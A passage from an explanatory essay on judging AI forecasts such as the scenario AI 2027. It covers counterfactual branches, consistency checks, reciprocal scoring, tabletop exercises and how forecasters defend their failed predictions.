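In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another rival explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier speedup to AI doing research, because AI agents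 weren't good enough then.

Two jumps of similar size can have different causes, but an evaluator can test whether reasoning training explains both by tracking Anthropic's scores after its jump. OpenAI's scores rose at a roughly steady rate after its own. If reasoning training explains Anthropic's jump too, its scores should also settle into a steady, faster rate. If research done by AI is responsible, the rate should keep increasing as the AI improves, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

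### Secret inputs and refitted models

Outsiders can't do a full rerun for Anthropic because the company redacted many of the inputs. According to 凤凰网, METR's public report includes the trend in internal test scores but omits METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and important research inputs. Readers can therefore check that scores rose faster, but they have to rely on METR for how much of the increase came from AI.

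Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power between uses. The computing figures would help test Tadepalli's argument, especially if other companies published comparable figures and outside evaluators checked them.

Until then, an evaluator can run the model over a range of plausible inputs. In the invented example, suppose outsiders know only that computing power grew between 5-fold and 20-fold. The rerun then gives a gain of 10.5 to 19.5 points, and the mechanism error is between −3.5 and +5.5 points. The model could be slightly pessimistic or clearly too optimistic, so reporting only the one-point error from the earlier calculation would be misleading.

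When a forecaster has published only a story, there may be no model to freeze, but an evaluator can sometimes write down a simple version of the stated reasoning. A rough formula can be good enough. The MIT Stone Center compares a simulation by Anton Korinek and colleagues with a product of four inputs. For three scenarios of AI's effect on productivity by 2030, the full model gives gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%, and the product gives 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%. The forecaster should agree to the simplified version before anyone enters the real inputs, so that neither the forecaster nor a critic can choose a version to get the result they want.

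Changing a model's settings afterwards to fit the outcome doesn't test the model. The AI Futures Project adjusted its settings in spring 2026 after new data on time horizons, and filtered its simulations in November. Both changes may have improved its forecasts, but producing 1.7 isn't evidence for a model that was adjusted to produce it. Evaluators should keep the August version's miss on record and start a new record for the filtered version.

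The model's median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher would be a weak first test, because a median implies even odds of a later arrival. A better test would be a forecast of how much AI will be speeding up research in May 2027, published beforehand with the assumed growth in computing power. If the forecast missed, the evaluator could rerun the model with the actual growth and see how much of the error remained.

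## Judging branches that never happened

Rerunning a mechanism with actual inputs tests it only under conditions that occurred, and much of a scenario may depend on conditions that never do. For example, *AI 2027* forecasts what would follow the theft of a leading American model. If no such theft happens, that forecast is void and gets no score, and an evaluator who still wants to know whether it was right has to rely on indirect evidence.

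Without evidence of what would have happened, people tend to choose the answer that suits them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Philip Tetlock says conservatives find it obvious that the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals find it just as obvious that the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. He compares this to running a medical trial and making up the data for the control group. A forecaster whose scenario failed can likewise make up what would have happened if the early steps had gone as predicted, and so can the scenario's critics.

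### What "would have" means

Suppose it is January 2028 and nobody has reported a theft. Compare these two sentences:

- If China stole a leading American model in 2027, the theft stayed secret.
- If China had stolen a leading American model in 2027, the theft would have stayed secret.

The "stole" sentence is almost certainly true, since we know that no report has appeared. The "had stolen" sentence is doubtful, because a theft might well have leaked. Philosophers call the first an *indicative conditional*, which is about what really happened, supposing we learned one more fact. They call the second a *counterfactual*, because it is about events we believe didn't happen.

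In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known way of judging counterfactuals. He imagined all the ways the world could have been, which he called possible worlds, and ranked them by how similar they are to ours. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the most similar worlds where A does. Suppose we ask how a Chinese company would have done if China had stolen the model. We can ignore a world where the company fell behind because an earthquake destroyed its datacentres after the theft, since the earthquake is an extra difference that the theft doesn't require. For most events, Lewis's method amounts to keeping history as it was until shortly before A, making the smallest change that brings A about, and letting events run on from there.

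People can still disagree about what to hold fixed. Suppose China never makes the national AI push described in *AI 2027*, and no theft happens. An evaluator asks whether a theft in February 2027 would have put a Chinese company within two months of the best American one by August. As made-up numbers, say the chance is 80% if China has made the push, so that its companies pool their chips, and 40% if it hasn't.

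| What the evaluator assumes | Chance of a close Chinese company |
|---|---|
| A theft happens and there is still no push | 40% |
| A theft happens, which makes it 75% likely that there was a push too | 70% |
| A theft happens after a push, as in the story | 80% |

Lewis's method gives 40%, because a theft requires only a successful spy, while a national push would require changing much more of history. A forecaster should have said 70% in advance for a world where a theft occurs, because countries that steal models are more likely to be making a push (the confounding problem from the section on conditional forecasts). The 80% is closest to what Kokotajlo and his co-authors claimed, so a critic who shows that a theft alone would have achieved little hasn't refuted them.

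An evaluator should write down what stays fixed before looking for evidence. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues did this when they asked forecasters how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They told the forecasters to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same, so nobody had to guess what political crisis might have led to the policy.

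A counterfactual can be true because of events the forecaster couldn't have foreseen. Suppose a fire at a factory in Taiwan cut American companies' supply of chips in spring 2027. A theft in February wouldn't have prevented the fire, so Lewis's method keeps the fire in the imagined scenario, and a Chinese company with the stolen model might have caught up mainly because of it. The counterfactual could then be true even if the forecaster understood nothing about theft. To judge the forecaster, an evaluator should ask how likely the result was given what people could know when the forecast was made.

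### Places where the condition did happen

The best evidence about a branch usually comes from a similar case in which its condition came true. In a *natural experiment*, outside circumstances make the condition true in some places and not in others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a court might order one of three similar AI companies to stop using its own coding model for six months because of a copyright dispute that has nothing to do with how fast the company's research was going. If the company then falls behind the other two, that is evidence about how slowly all three would have progressed without AI's help. It might also have fallen behind by chance, so several such rulings would be much more informative than one.

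If a forecast says that stealing a model would let the thief catch up with its developer, and no theft happens, an evaluator can look at public releases instead. When a developer lets anyone download a model, its competitors get the same file that a thief would have taken, and the evaluator can check whether they then catch up. The result is hard to interpret because developers usually keep their best models private. Even if competitors gain little from an older model, a thief could gain a great deal from the newest one.

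Karger and colleagues used analogues to check the COVID-19 forecasts, which ranked 13 possible American policies by how many deaths each would prevent in 2020. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures. The forecasters had similarly ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked better than other measures.

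Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones in the United States. They may be right, but a forecaster can offer the same defence whenever a similar case contradicts the forecast. The comparison is more convincing if people agree beforehand which cases are similar enough to count. The regional comparisons also weren't clean natural experiments, because governments often imposed restrictions in response to rising infections.

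### Replaying history in a simulation

A simulation can go back to the same moment, change one thing and run again. Some simulations represent a real place. Lustick and Tetlock's replication materials for “The simulation manifesto” come from a model of politics in Bangladesh. In 2013, researchers used the model to explore the country's possible futures and pasts on behalf of the American government. The results apply directly to a real case, but they are only as good as the model, as with reruns of a forecaster's own model.

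Other simulations don't represent anything real. They can't show what a theft of model weights would have done, but they can test how well people judge counterfactuals, because the researchers can find out the right answer. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, created a programme called FOCUS for this purpose. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that intelligence agencies base their lessons on claims about what would have worked in the past, and that there had been little research on how accurate such claims are.

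Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. In one of its four simulations, a computer played Civilization V, a game about building empires, against itself. Forecasters received a long report on one finished game, in which the Inca had become the strongest civilisation by turn 500. They then had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had rerun the game many times with the river dry.

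The forecasters could run 50 ordinary games to see how things tended to go, but according to Tetlock, whose team took part, the rules forbade them to test the changed conditions or use machine learning. This was meant to leave them about as ignorant as real analysts. Ezra Karger, then a member of the team, used the 50 games to work out how common each outcome was before he considered the river. Each game had six civilisations, which gave him 300 cases.

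Four teams competed, including a control group of intelligence studies students. Superforecasters from the Good Judgment team won, with accuracy 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's. A team from Raytheon BBN, a research company, was 0.37 standard deviations above the control group. Raytheon BBN had recruited members of the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and led them through an eight-step process that alternated between individual work and discussion. The fourth team did about as well as the students. In the hardest simulation, a pandemic, forecasters saw data from one county and had to predict the effect of closing schools across a whole island. The superforecasters won there too, and the epidemiologists who had advised them were "way off", according to Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers.

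These results suggest that some people are better than others at judging counterfactuals. The reason is less clear, because the superforecasters had been selected for their forecasting records and also worked in an unusually disciplined way. Little has been published about the results. Quartz reported the scores before any research on the round had appeared. IARPA's summary says that hundreds of people took part and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores.

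A later study from the Raytheon BBN team, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), is more relevant to scenarios. Teams of three spent 12 hours answering 18 counterfactual questions about one of five simulations, and the researchers tried different ways of combining the members' forecasts. Including each person's earlier forecasts along with their final ones helped most. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what really happened in the game made the combined forecast slightly worse.

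This result is a weak reason to be cautious about assuming that an author who was right about the steps that happened is also right about the ones that didn't. The differences were tiny (an improvement of 0.0066 for the best method and a loss of 0.0019 for weighting by accuracy), and Widmer and colleagues give no margins of error.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have since given language models a similar test in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. They copied a saved game at turn 60, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on. On average, each of the nine models they examined forecast the changed game better when told about the change. The gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

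Lee and colleagues also checked whether just adding an "if" to the question affected Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the content of the condition. But in this test the reaction made its forecasts much worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. They call these tests demonstrations, and two simple changes to one game are too few to show how well models handle counterfactuals.

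### How far games carry over to real history

Tetlock thinks Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes interact and feed back on one another, some moves can't be undone, and chance plays an unknown part. At the time of the interview, he still called applying the game's lessons to real history a complicated question. Don Moore, a psychologist who had worked on an earlier Good Judgment project, was more sceptical. He told Quartz that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may remain overconfident in others.

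A little evidence suggests that skill at forecasting the game carries over to real-world questions. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between scores on the two among 30 language models. But these were ordinary forecasts, without a changed condition. They also warn that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do.

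The biggest difference for AI scenarios is that there is no large set of earlier races to superintelligence to study. Karger's method depended on counting ordinary outcomes first, and the game's rules were the same every time. FOCUS therefore supports asking people with good track records and having them work methodically, but it doesn't directly support any particular claim about what a stolen model would have done.

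### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Some errors are visible even if the condition never happens. Suppose a forecaster gives A, the theft, a 50% chance and B, a close Chinese company, an 80% chance given A. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so the overall chance of B must be at least 40%. It can be at most 90%, which would mean that B also happens in all of the 50% of cases without a theft.

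If the forecaster also gives B a 30% chance, at least one of the three numbers is wrong whatever happens. Another set of numbers gets a lower total penalty in every case, as with the contradictory forecasts in the section on conditional forecasts.

| What happens | Penalty for 50%, 80% and 30% | Penalty for 46%, 75% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, and a Chinese company is close | 0.780 | 0.777 |
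| Theft, and none is close | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| No theft, and a Chinese company is close | 0.740 | 0.634 |
| No theft, and none is close | 0.340 | 0.334 |

The check doesn't show which number is wrong. The forecaster could fix the inconsistency by raising B to 40%, lowering the theft to 37%, or lowering B given A to 60%. Numbers that fit together can still be badly wrong. A forecaster who gives 50% for the theft, 80% for B given A and 45% for B passes the check even if a theft would have made no difference to B.

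This check is also least useful for unlikely branches. If the forecaster gives A a 5% chance and B a 30% chance, any number from 0% to 100% for B given A is consistent with those estimates. Many later branches in a scenario are this unlikely. Tetlock suggests other logical checks for rare events, such as comparing a category with its parts. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophic cyberattack by an AI is more likely than one of any kind has made a mistake, even if neither ever happens.

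*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned such checks into a measure for AI systems. In one check, a model gives the probability of P, of Q given P, and of both P and Q. An imaginary trader then picks three probabilities that are consistent with each other and that outscore the model's by the same amount in every possible outcome. The size of this guaranteed margin measures how inconsistent the model's probabilities are.

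Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to P, 80% to Q if P happens, and 30% to P and Q both happening, although the last number should be 40%. By the paper's formulas, the trader would answer about 46%, 76% and 35%. The trader would then beat the model by 0.011 on the logarithmic score whether P and Q both happened, only P happened, or P didn't happen. If the model had instead given 10% to P and Q both happening, the trader's guaranteed advantage would be 0.135, about twelve times as large.

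The researchers can calculate a model's consistency as soon as it answers, before any forecast resolves. They also found that more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately, so consistency is useful for choosing between forecasters, but it can't replace evidence about the branch itself.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

When no outcome will ever be available, a grader can compare a forecast with the judgement of other skilled people. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser divides good forecasters into groups that can't talk to each other and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to work out the truth themselves. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people naturally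 settle on when they can't coordinate.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and expects research to lead to the same number, the only sensible choice is to do the research too.

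Forecasters also have a reason to ignore a fact they know if the other group is unlikely to find it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They also recommend keeping team membership anonymous so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

The organisers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, including vaccinations, oil prices and temperatures. The organisers promised some of them prizes for accuracy and others prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

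| Group | Median error, main measure | Median error, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting reality. On the second measure, which also accounted for the width of people's ranges, it did slightly but statistically significantly worse. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the questions were about the next few weeks, and the superforecasters on the panel were good at them, so the test doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong.

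In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters separately ranked 13 COVID-19 policies, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams also predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

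The teams were paid to agree with each other, so nobody lost money for these misses. The ranking may still have been right, since one policy can be better than another whether the epidemic is large or small. But the two teams read the same news and epidemiological models, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent measurements. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

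*Proxy scoring* is a related method, which Jens Witkowski, Pavel Atanasov and two co-authors proposed in 2017. The forecaster gives their own probability for the event, and the grader applies an ordinary scoring rule with an estimate, such as the average of a skilled crowd, in place of the missing outcome:

penalty = (stated probability − proxy)²

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they expect the proxy to be, so they have a reason to be honest as long as they think the proxy is right on average. If they think it is 20 percentage points too low, they do best by reporting a number 20 points below what they believe.

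Shared errors are a serious problem in AI forecasting. Benjamin Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than almost anyone else. Suppose a panel gives rapid AI-driven research a 5% chance, and a forecaster has good reasons to say 30%. Under either method, the forecaster would get a penalty of 0.0625 for saying 30% and none for saying 5%, so someone who was right about the pace of AI would learn to report the panel's estimate instead of their own.

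Karger and colleagues mention a variation that partly avoids this, in which the organiser identifies the main schools of thought and asks forecasters to predict what each would say. For a branch of *AI 2027*, people could predict the answers of its authors and of Narayanan and Kapoor. A good score would show that someone understood both positions, though it would not show which one was true. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such measures for long-range scenarios as a supplement to scoring for accuracy. An evaluator should do the same, and never add a reciprocal score to a score based on real outcomes.

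### What tabletop exercises can show

Tabletop exercises, like the roughly 25 behind *AI 2027*, let people act out a branch that may never happen. They can reveal moves the author hadn't considered, or show that a step needs the cooperation of someone who has strong reasons to refuse. If experienced officials play the members of a committee and none of them can find a legal way to shut down OpenBrain's AI, the author has to explain how the real committee would do it.

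These exercises are much weaker evidence about how likely an outcome is. They aren't independent samples of real crises, because the organisers choose the players and write the opening situation, and players may take risks they would avoid if real lives were at stake. Even if they were independent samples, an outcome that never appeared in 25 of them could still have a chance of up to about 11%, since the probability of it never appearing would then be 0.89²⁵, or about 5%.

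These exercises are least able to test the scenario's technology. When the person running the game announces that the AI has made research 50 times faster, the players' reactions can't show whether that would happen. Someone playing a deceptive AI also can't show that real training produces deception. The exercises are therefore more relevant to the committee's vote in October 2027 than to the discovery that leads to it.

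An organiser can learn more by replaying the same crisis with one detail changed. Suppose 24 groups play the vote, with 12 randomly assigned a Chinese rival that is two months behind and 12 a rival that is a year behind. If 9 groups with the close rival continue using the AI, compared with 4 of the others, that supports the link between a close race and taking risks. The evidence would still be modest, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

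Language models could make it cheap to run many more games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which people play open-ended war games alongside or against characters run by language models. A thousand such games would remove most of the uncertainty due to chance. But if the models were more cautious than real officials, the results would still be skewed towards caution, so an organiser should first check that the models vote as human groups do in the same game.

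## Telling a fair defence from an excuse

When a forecast fails, its author can often explain why the failure shouldn't count. A war may have intervened, or the date may have been wrong but the event is still coming. Such explanations are sometimes true, so an evaluator who rejects them all will sometimes penalise good reasoning. But authors have a strong motive to find them, and research shows that expert forecasters use them unevenly.

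### How experts explained their failures

Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated how likely each one was. For some questions, Tetlock also asked how likely each outcome would be if the expert's own view of the situation was right, and if a rival view was right. Once he knew the outcome, he could use the ratio of its two likelihoods to calculate how far the expert should have moved towards the rival view, and compare that with how far the expert did move.

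Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts reacted when their conditional forecasts succeeded or failed. Experts whose forecasts had failed were more likely to question whether events had been a fair test of their views. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book about the research, Collins notes that forecasters who started out thinking they were good at forecasting ended up sounding like radical sceptics about it.

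In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. LeCompte's review of the book reports how much each group changed its views, as a share of the change the likelihood ratio implied.

| | After a failed forecast | After a successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

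If an expert's confidence in their own view should fall from 50% to 25% after a miss, then at these rates a fox's would fall to about 35% and a hedgehog's only to about 45%. Foxes changed their confidence too little, but by about the same share of the correct amount whether their forecasts had been right or wrong. Hedgehogs made most of the increase they should have made after a correct forecast, but very little of the decrease they should have made after a miss.

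Losing forecasters have more reason to re-examine a test, and some will find real faults in it. Their treatment of near misses is harder to excuse. Experts commonly said their own failed forecasts had almost come true, but Collins points out that hardly any made the same allowance for a rival. When Tetlock gave experts partial credit for near misses, hedgehogs gained more than foxes because they had more misses, but they caught up only if the credit was implausibly large.

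The experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate. An evaluator should therefore work from the original dated forecast rather than anyone's memory of it.

### What would support each defence

Tetlock heard similar explanations outside his study. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising one of his talks, lists what experts said about the Iraq War instead of admitting that their theory was wrong: that it almost went their way, that it was the right mistake to make, and that they would be proved right later. Here is what would make each of the main defences believable.

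| Defence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | A dated text that names the condition, and proof that it failed |
| An outside shock intervened | A shock unrelated to the forecast's subject, with an effect large enough to explain the miss |
| It almost happened | Records showing that some small, specific change would have reversed the outcome |
| Only the timing was off | Earlier steps that happened in the right order, and a new deadline |
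| It was the right mistake to make | A statement from before the outcome of how likely the event was and what each kind of error would cost |
| Unlikely things happen | Many other forecasts, in which events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time |

The defence that a condition failed is strongest when the forecaster stated the condition precisely. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives an example of a vague forecast, that a policy "might" have a certain result, all else being equal. All else is never equal outside a laboratory, so the forecaster can always say that the condition failed. Readers can also take "might" to mean anything from 10% to 90%.

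Some experts argue that tests like Tetlock's are unfair because what they are really skilled at is conditional forecasting. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), Robin Hanson replied to the economist John Cochrane that graders can score conditional forecasts too, although they need many more of them. He asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study, and expected that most academics would demand a lot in return for competing in public. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part.

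Any particular outside shock is hard to predict, but at least one is likely over several years. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a single-author post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2025, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth for this reason. It lists tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan and the criminal conviction of an important chief executive as examples of events that could interrupt the story, and argues that surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. A forecaster could fairly say that nobody expected a particular tariff, but setting dates that left no room for any delay was an avoidable mistake.

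A grader who gives credit for near misses should also deduct some for narrow successes. Suppose an author gets five of ten claims right, and three of the failures and two of the successes are close. Giving half a point for each near miss raises the score from 5 to 6.5. Deducting half a point for each narrow success then lowers it to 5.5.

The defence "it was the right mistake to make" can justify a decision but not a probability. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance may be right to prepare for it, just as people sensibly insure houses that never burn down. But if they believed 10% and published 60% to get attention, the forecast was bad even if the preparations were worth making. A claim of bad luck has to be judged over a long record, because it becomes much less plausible each time a forecaster makes it. One surprise with a forecast chance of 10% is unremarkable, but three independent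 ones in a row would happen only one time in a thousand.

LeCompte also lists the claim that the future is hopelessly unpredictable. Kokotajlo and colleagues said something close to this in advance when they wrote in *AI 2027* that they had set themselves "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. Because they said so before the outcome was known, they can fairly ask for leniency about the details of late 2027, but not about 2025 and 2026, since they described that part of the forecast as much better grounded.

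### Was 2027 only the most likely year?

*AI 2027* added the note about modal and median dates to its home page in November 2025, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the distinction was devised only when 2027 began to look too early.

But the team had already made this point in April. Astral Codex Ten gave the later medians when it announced the scenario, and a MIRI post that month explained the difference between mode and median. The post also predicted that people would later think the scenario was too fast, and its author wished the team had put its own warning somewhere more visible than places like the first footnote.

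The authors didn't invent the defence afterwards, but they hadn't made it easy to find. Their home page called the scenario "our best guess", under a title with a year in it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they conceded that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled when he learned of Kokotajlo's later dates. An evaluator should accept the defence when grading the forecast, but mark the authors down for how they presented it.

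The word "modal" also makes the choice of year sound more deliberate than it was. The team started with Kokotajlo's median year and kept it even after his median moved later, partly because changing it would have been annoying, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten.

Other forecasts also had medians later than their most likely year. MIRI pointed to AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold that peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, a grader who counts that against *AI 2027* because 2027 was its most likely year should also count it against those forecasts.

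Accepting the defence commits the authors to the later dates. The story's takeoff is centred on the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. If Kokotajlo's median of 2028 meant the middle of that year, he expected it to take about 39 months, which is 69% of the story's pace. The 65% that his team measured in February 2026 was therefore slower than the story predicted but close to what he expected. Lifland's median of 2030 for the superhuman coder implied a pace of only about 37%, so progress was much faster than he expected. These figures assume a constant pace, and either forecaster may have expected the delays to come later.

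If the takeoff does happen in 2027, the story will have had the right year and the forecasters' medians will have been too late. The forecasters should then accept a worse score than someone who had put most of their probability on 2027. They can't be graded on their medians if the takeoff comes late and on the story if it comes on time. The note also covers only the date of AGI, so it doesn't excuse their prediction of a Chinese AI push in mid-2026, which didn't happen, or their overestimate of public attention.

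### When a slowdown voids a forecast

A forecast of how fast AI will improve depends on whether people try to slow it down. When the authors adopted their "technically feasible" condition in August 2026, they admitted that their supplementary materials had implied the opposite, that the dates already allowed for slowdowns. They hadn't thought about it much, and some of them had been assuming no slowdown.

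The new condition fits the original scenario especially badly because the scenario includes a decision about whether to slow down. If a government had stopped AI development in 2026, the scenario would have been wrong about when that decision came.

Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" would also excuse any failure, because companies always lose some time to building permits, fundraising and lawsuits, and so never quite meet the condition. The forecasts of November 2026, in which Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, use the more practical condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A shortage of electricity wouldn't void them, because nobody intends it as a way of slowing AI.

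A small test of the condition soon followed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. One likely reason the estimate is so much shorter than the training delay is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

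The delay is certainly deliberate, but by the authors' own estimate it isn't substantial. If they give the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, losing three days lowers that chance by about half a percentage point. Even moving every date by the full six weeks would lower it by only about seven points. If the researcher hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, they shouldn't cite this delay as the reason, and having published such a small estimate, they would find it hard to do so.

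Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and if it misses that date, it can't blame a delay of a few days either. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also finds that Anthropic never gave a clear probability, although phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%.

Several small delays could still add up. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and other companies could adopt similar rules. The forecasts should therefore include a threshold now. For example, they could become void if a named outside group judges that deliberate measures have together delayed the superhuman AI researcher by more than three months.

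A slowdown should void only the part of a forecast that covers the time after it begins. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 20% chance of arriving by the end of June 2027, 45% by the end of September and 65% by the end of December. If governments agree to a pause on 1 October and the researcher hasn't arrived, the December forecast is void, but the June and September forecasts still count, with squared-error penalties of 0.04 and 0.20.

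### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Lifland and colleagues also used their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies agree, belief in the forecast may prevent it from coming true, making it *self-defeating*. Scenarios are especially likely to contain self-defeating steps because their detail shows readers where they could intervene.

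*AI 2027* forecasts that China will steal a leading American model. Suppose no theft happens, and its authors say that companies improved their security because of the scenario. An evaluator can't accept this on their word, since a sceptic would also have expected no theft. In an invented example, the authors put the chance of a theft at 60% if security stays weak and 15% if it improves, while the sceptic puts it at 10% either way. The evaluator starts by treating the two views as equally likely.

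| What happens | Author's probability | Sceptic's probability | Confidence in author afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security stays weak, and there is no theft | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Security improves, and there is no theft | 85% | 90% | 49% |

If security really did improve, the author is excused from most of the blame but earns credit only if there is evidence that the danger was real. Suppose that, with better security, the author gives a 45% chance that investigators will catch spies in a failed attempt, and the sceptic gives it 5%. If investigators catch them, confidence in the author rises to 90%. If there is neither a theft nor a known attempt, it falls to 32%.

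Even a foiled theft wouldn't show that the scenario led the company to improve its security. Similarly, the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons helped make Hansen's 1988 climate forecast too high, but the forecast can't have caused the phase-out, because governments had signed the treaty on those chemicals in 1987 to protect the ozone layer.

The case for influence would be stronger if an internal memo from summer 2025 cited the scenario's theft chapter as a reason for a larger security budget, and an earlier plan had no such increase. It would be stronger still if a similar company ignored the warning and had its model stolen. So far, there is more evidence of attention than of influence. Marcus notes that Vice President Vance mentioned the scenario and that its arguments resemble Washington's talking points, but neither fact shows that an official changed a decision because of it.

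The authors' assessment would also make it hard for them to claim that they prevented a theft. In the story, OpenBrain can resist criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. In August 2026, the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level overall, although they might be doing better at protecting model weights. If companies are less secure than in the story and still nothing is stolen, better security is a poor explanation for why no theft happened.

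A scenario can also make its own steps more likely. Marcus argues that *AI 2027* works as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who think AGI is imminent will give them more money. If he is right, the scenario helped cause some of the investment it correctly predicted. But Marcus names no investor it persuaded, and critics need the same kind of evidence for this claim as the authors would need to claim that they had prevented a theft.

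Because people may act on a scenario's warning, forecasters can publish two probabilities in advance, one if people ignore the warning and one if they act on it, and say what would count as acting. If people prevent a theft because of the scenario, its authors deserve credit for its usefulness but not for its accuracy.

### Four questions to ask

1. **Did the author write the condition down before anyone knew the outcome?** The evaluator should check an archived copy. When the authors of *AI 2027* adopted their new condition in August 2026, they also edited their supplementary materials to match it.
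2. **Would the author have mentioned it after a success?** Someone who blames a failure on an unexpected chip shortage should also give up some credit for a success that came from an unexpected chip surplus.
3. **Does it apply equally to rivals?** If a forecast of rapid progress gets an extra year because of a recession, a forecast of slow progress should get the same allowance after an unexpected boom.
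4. **Does it expose the author to a new test?** "It will still happen" needs a date, and "the recession delayed it" needs a prediction of what will happen once the recession ends. If the author can't name a result that would prove the defence wrong, the original miss should stand.

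## Checking whether scenario planning improves decisions

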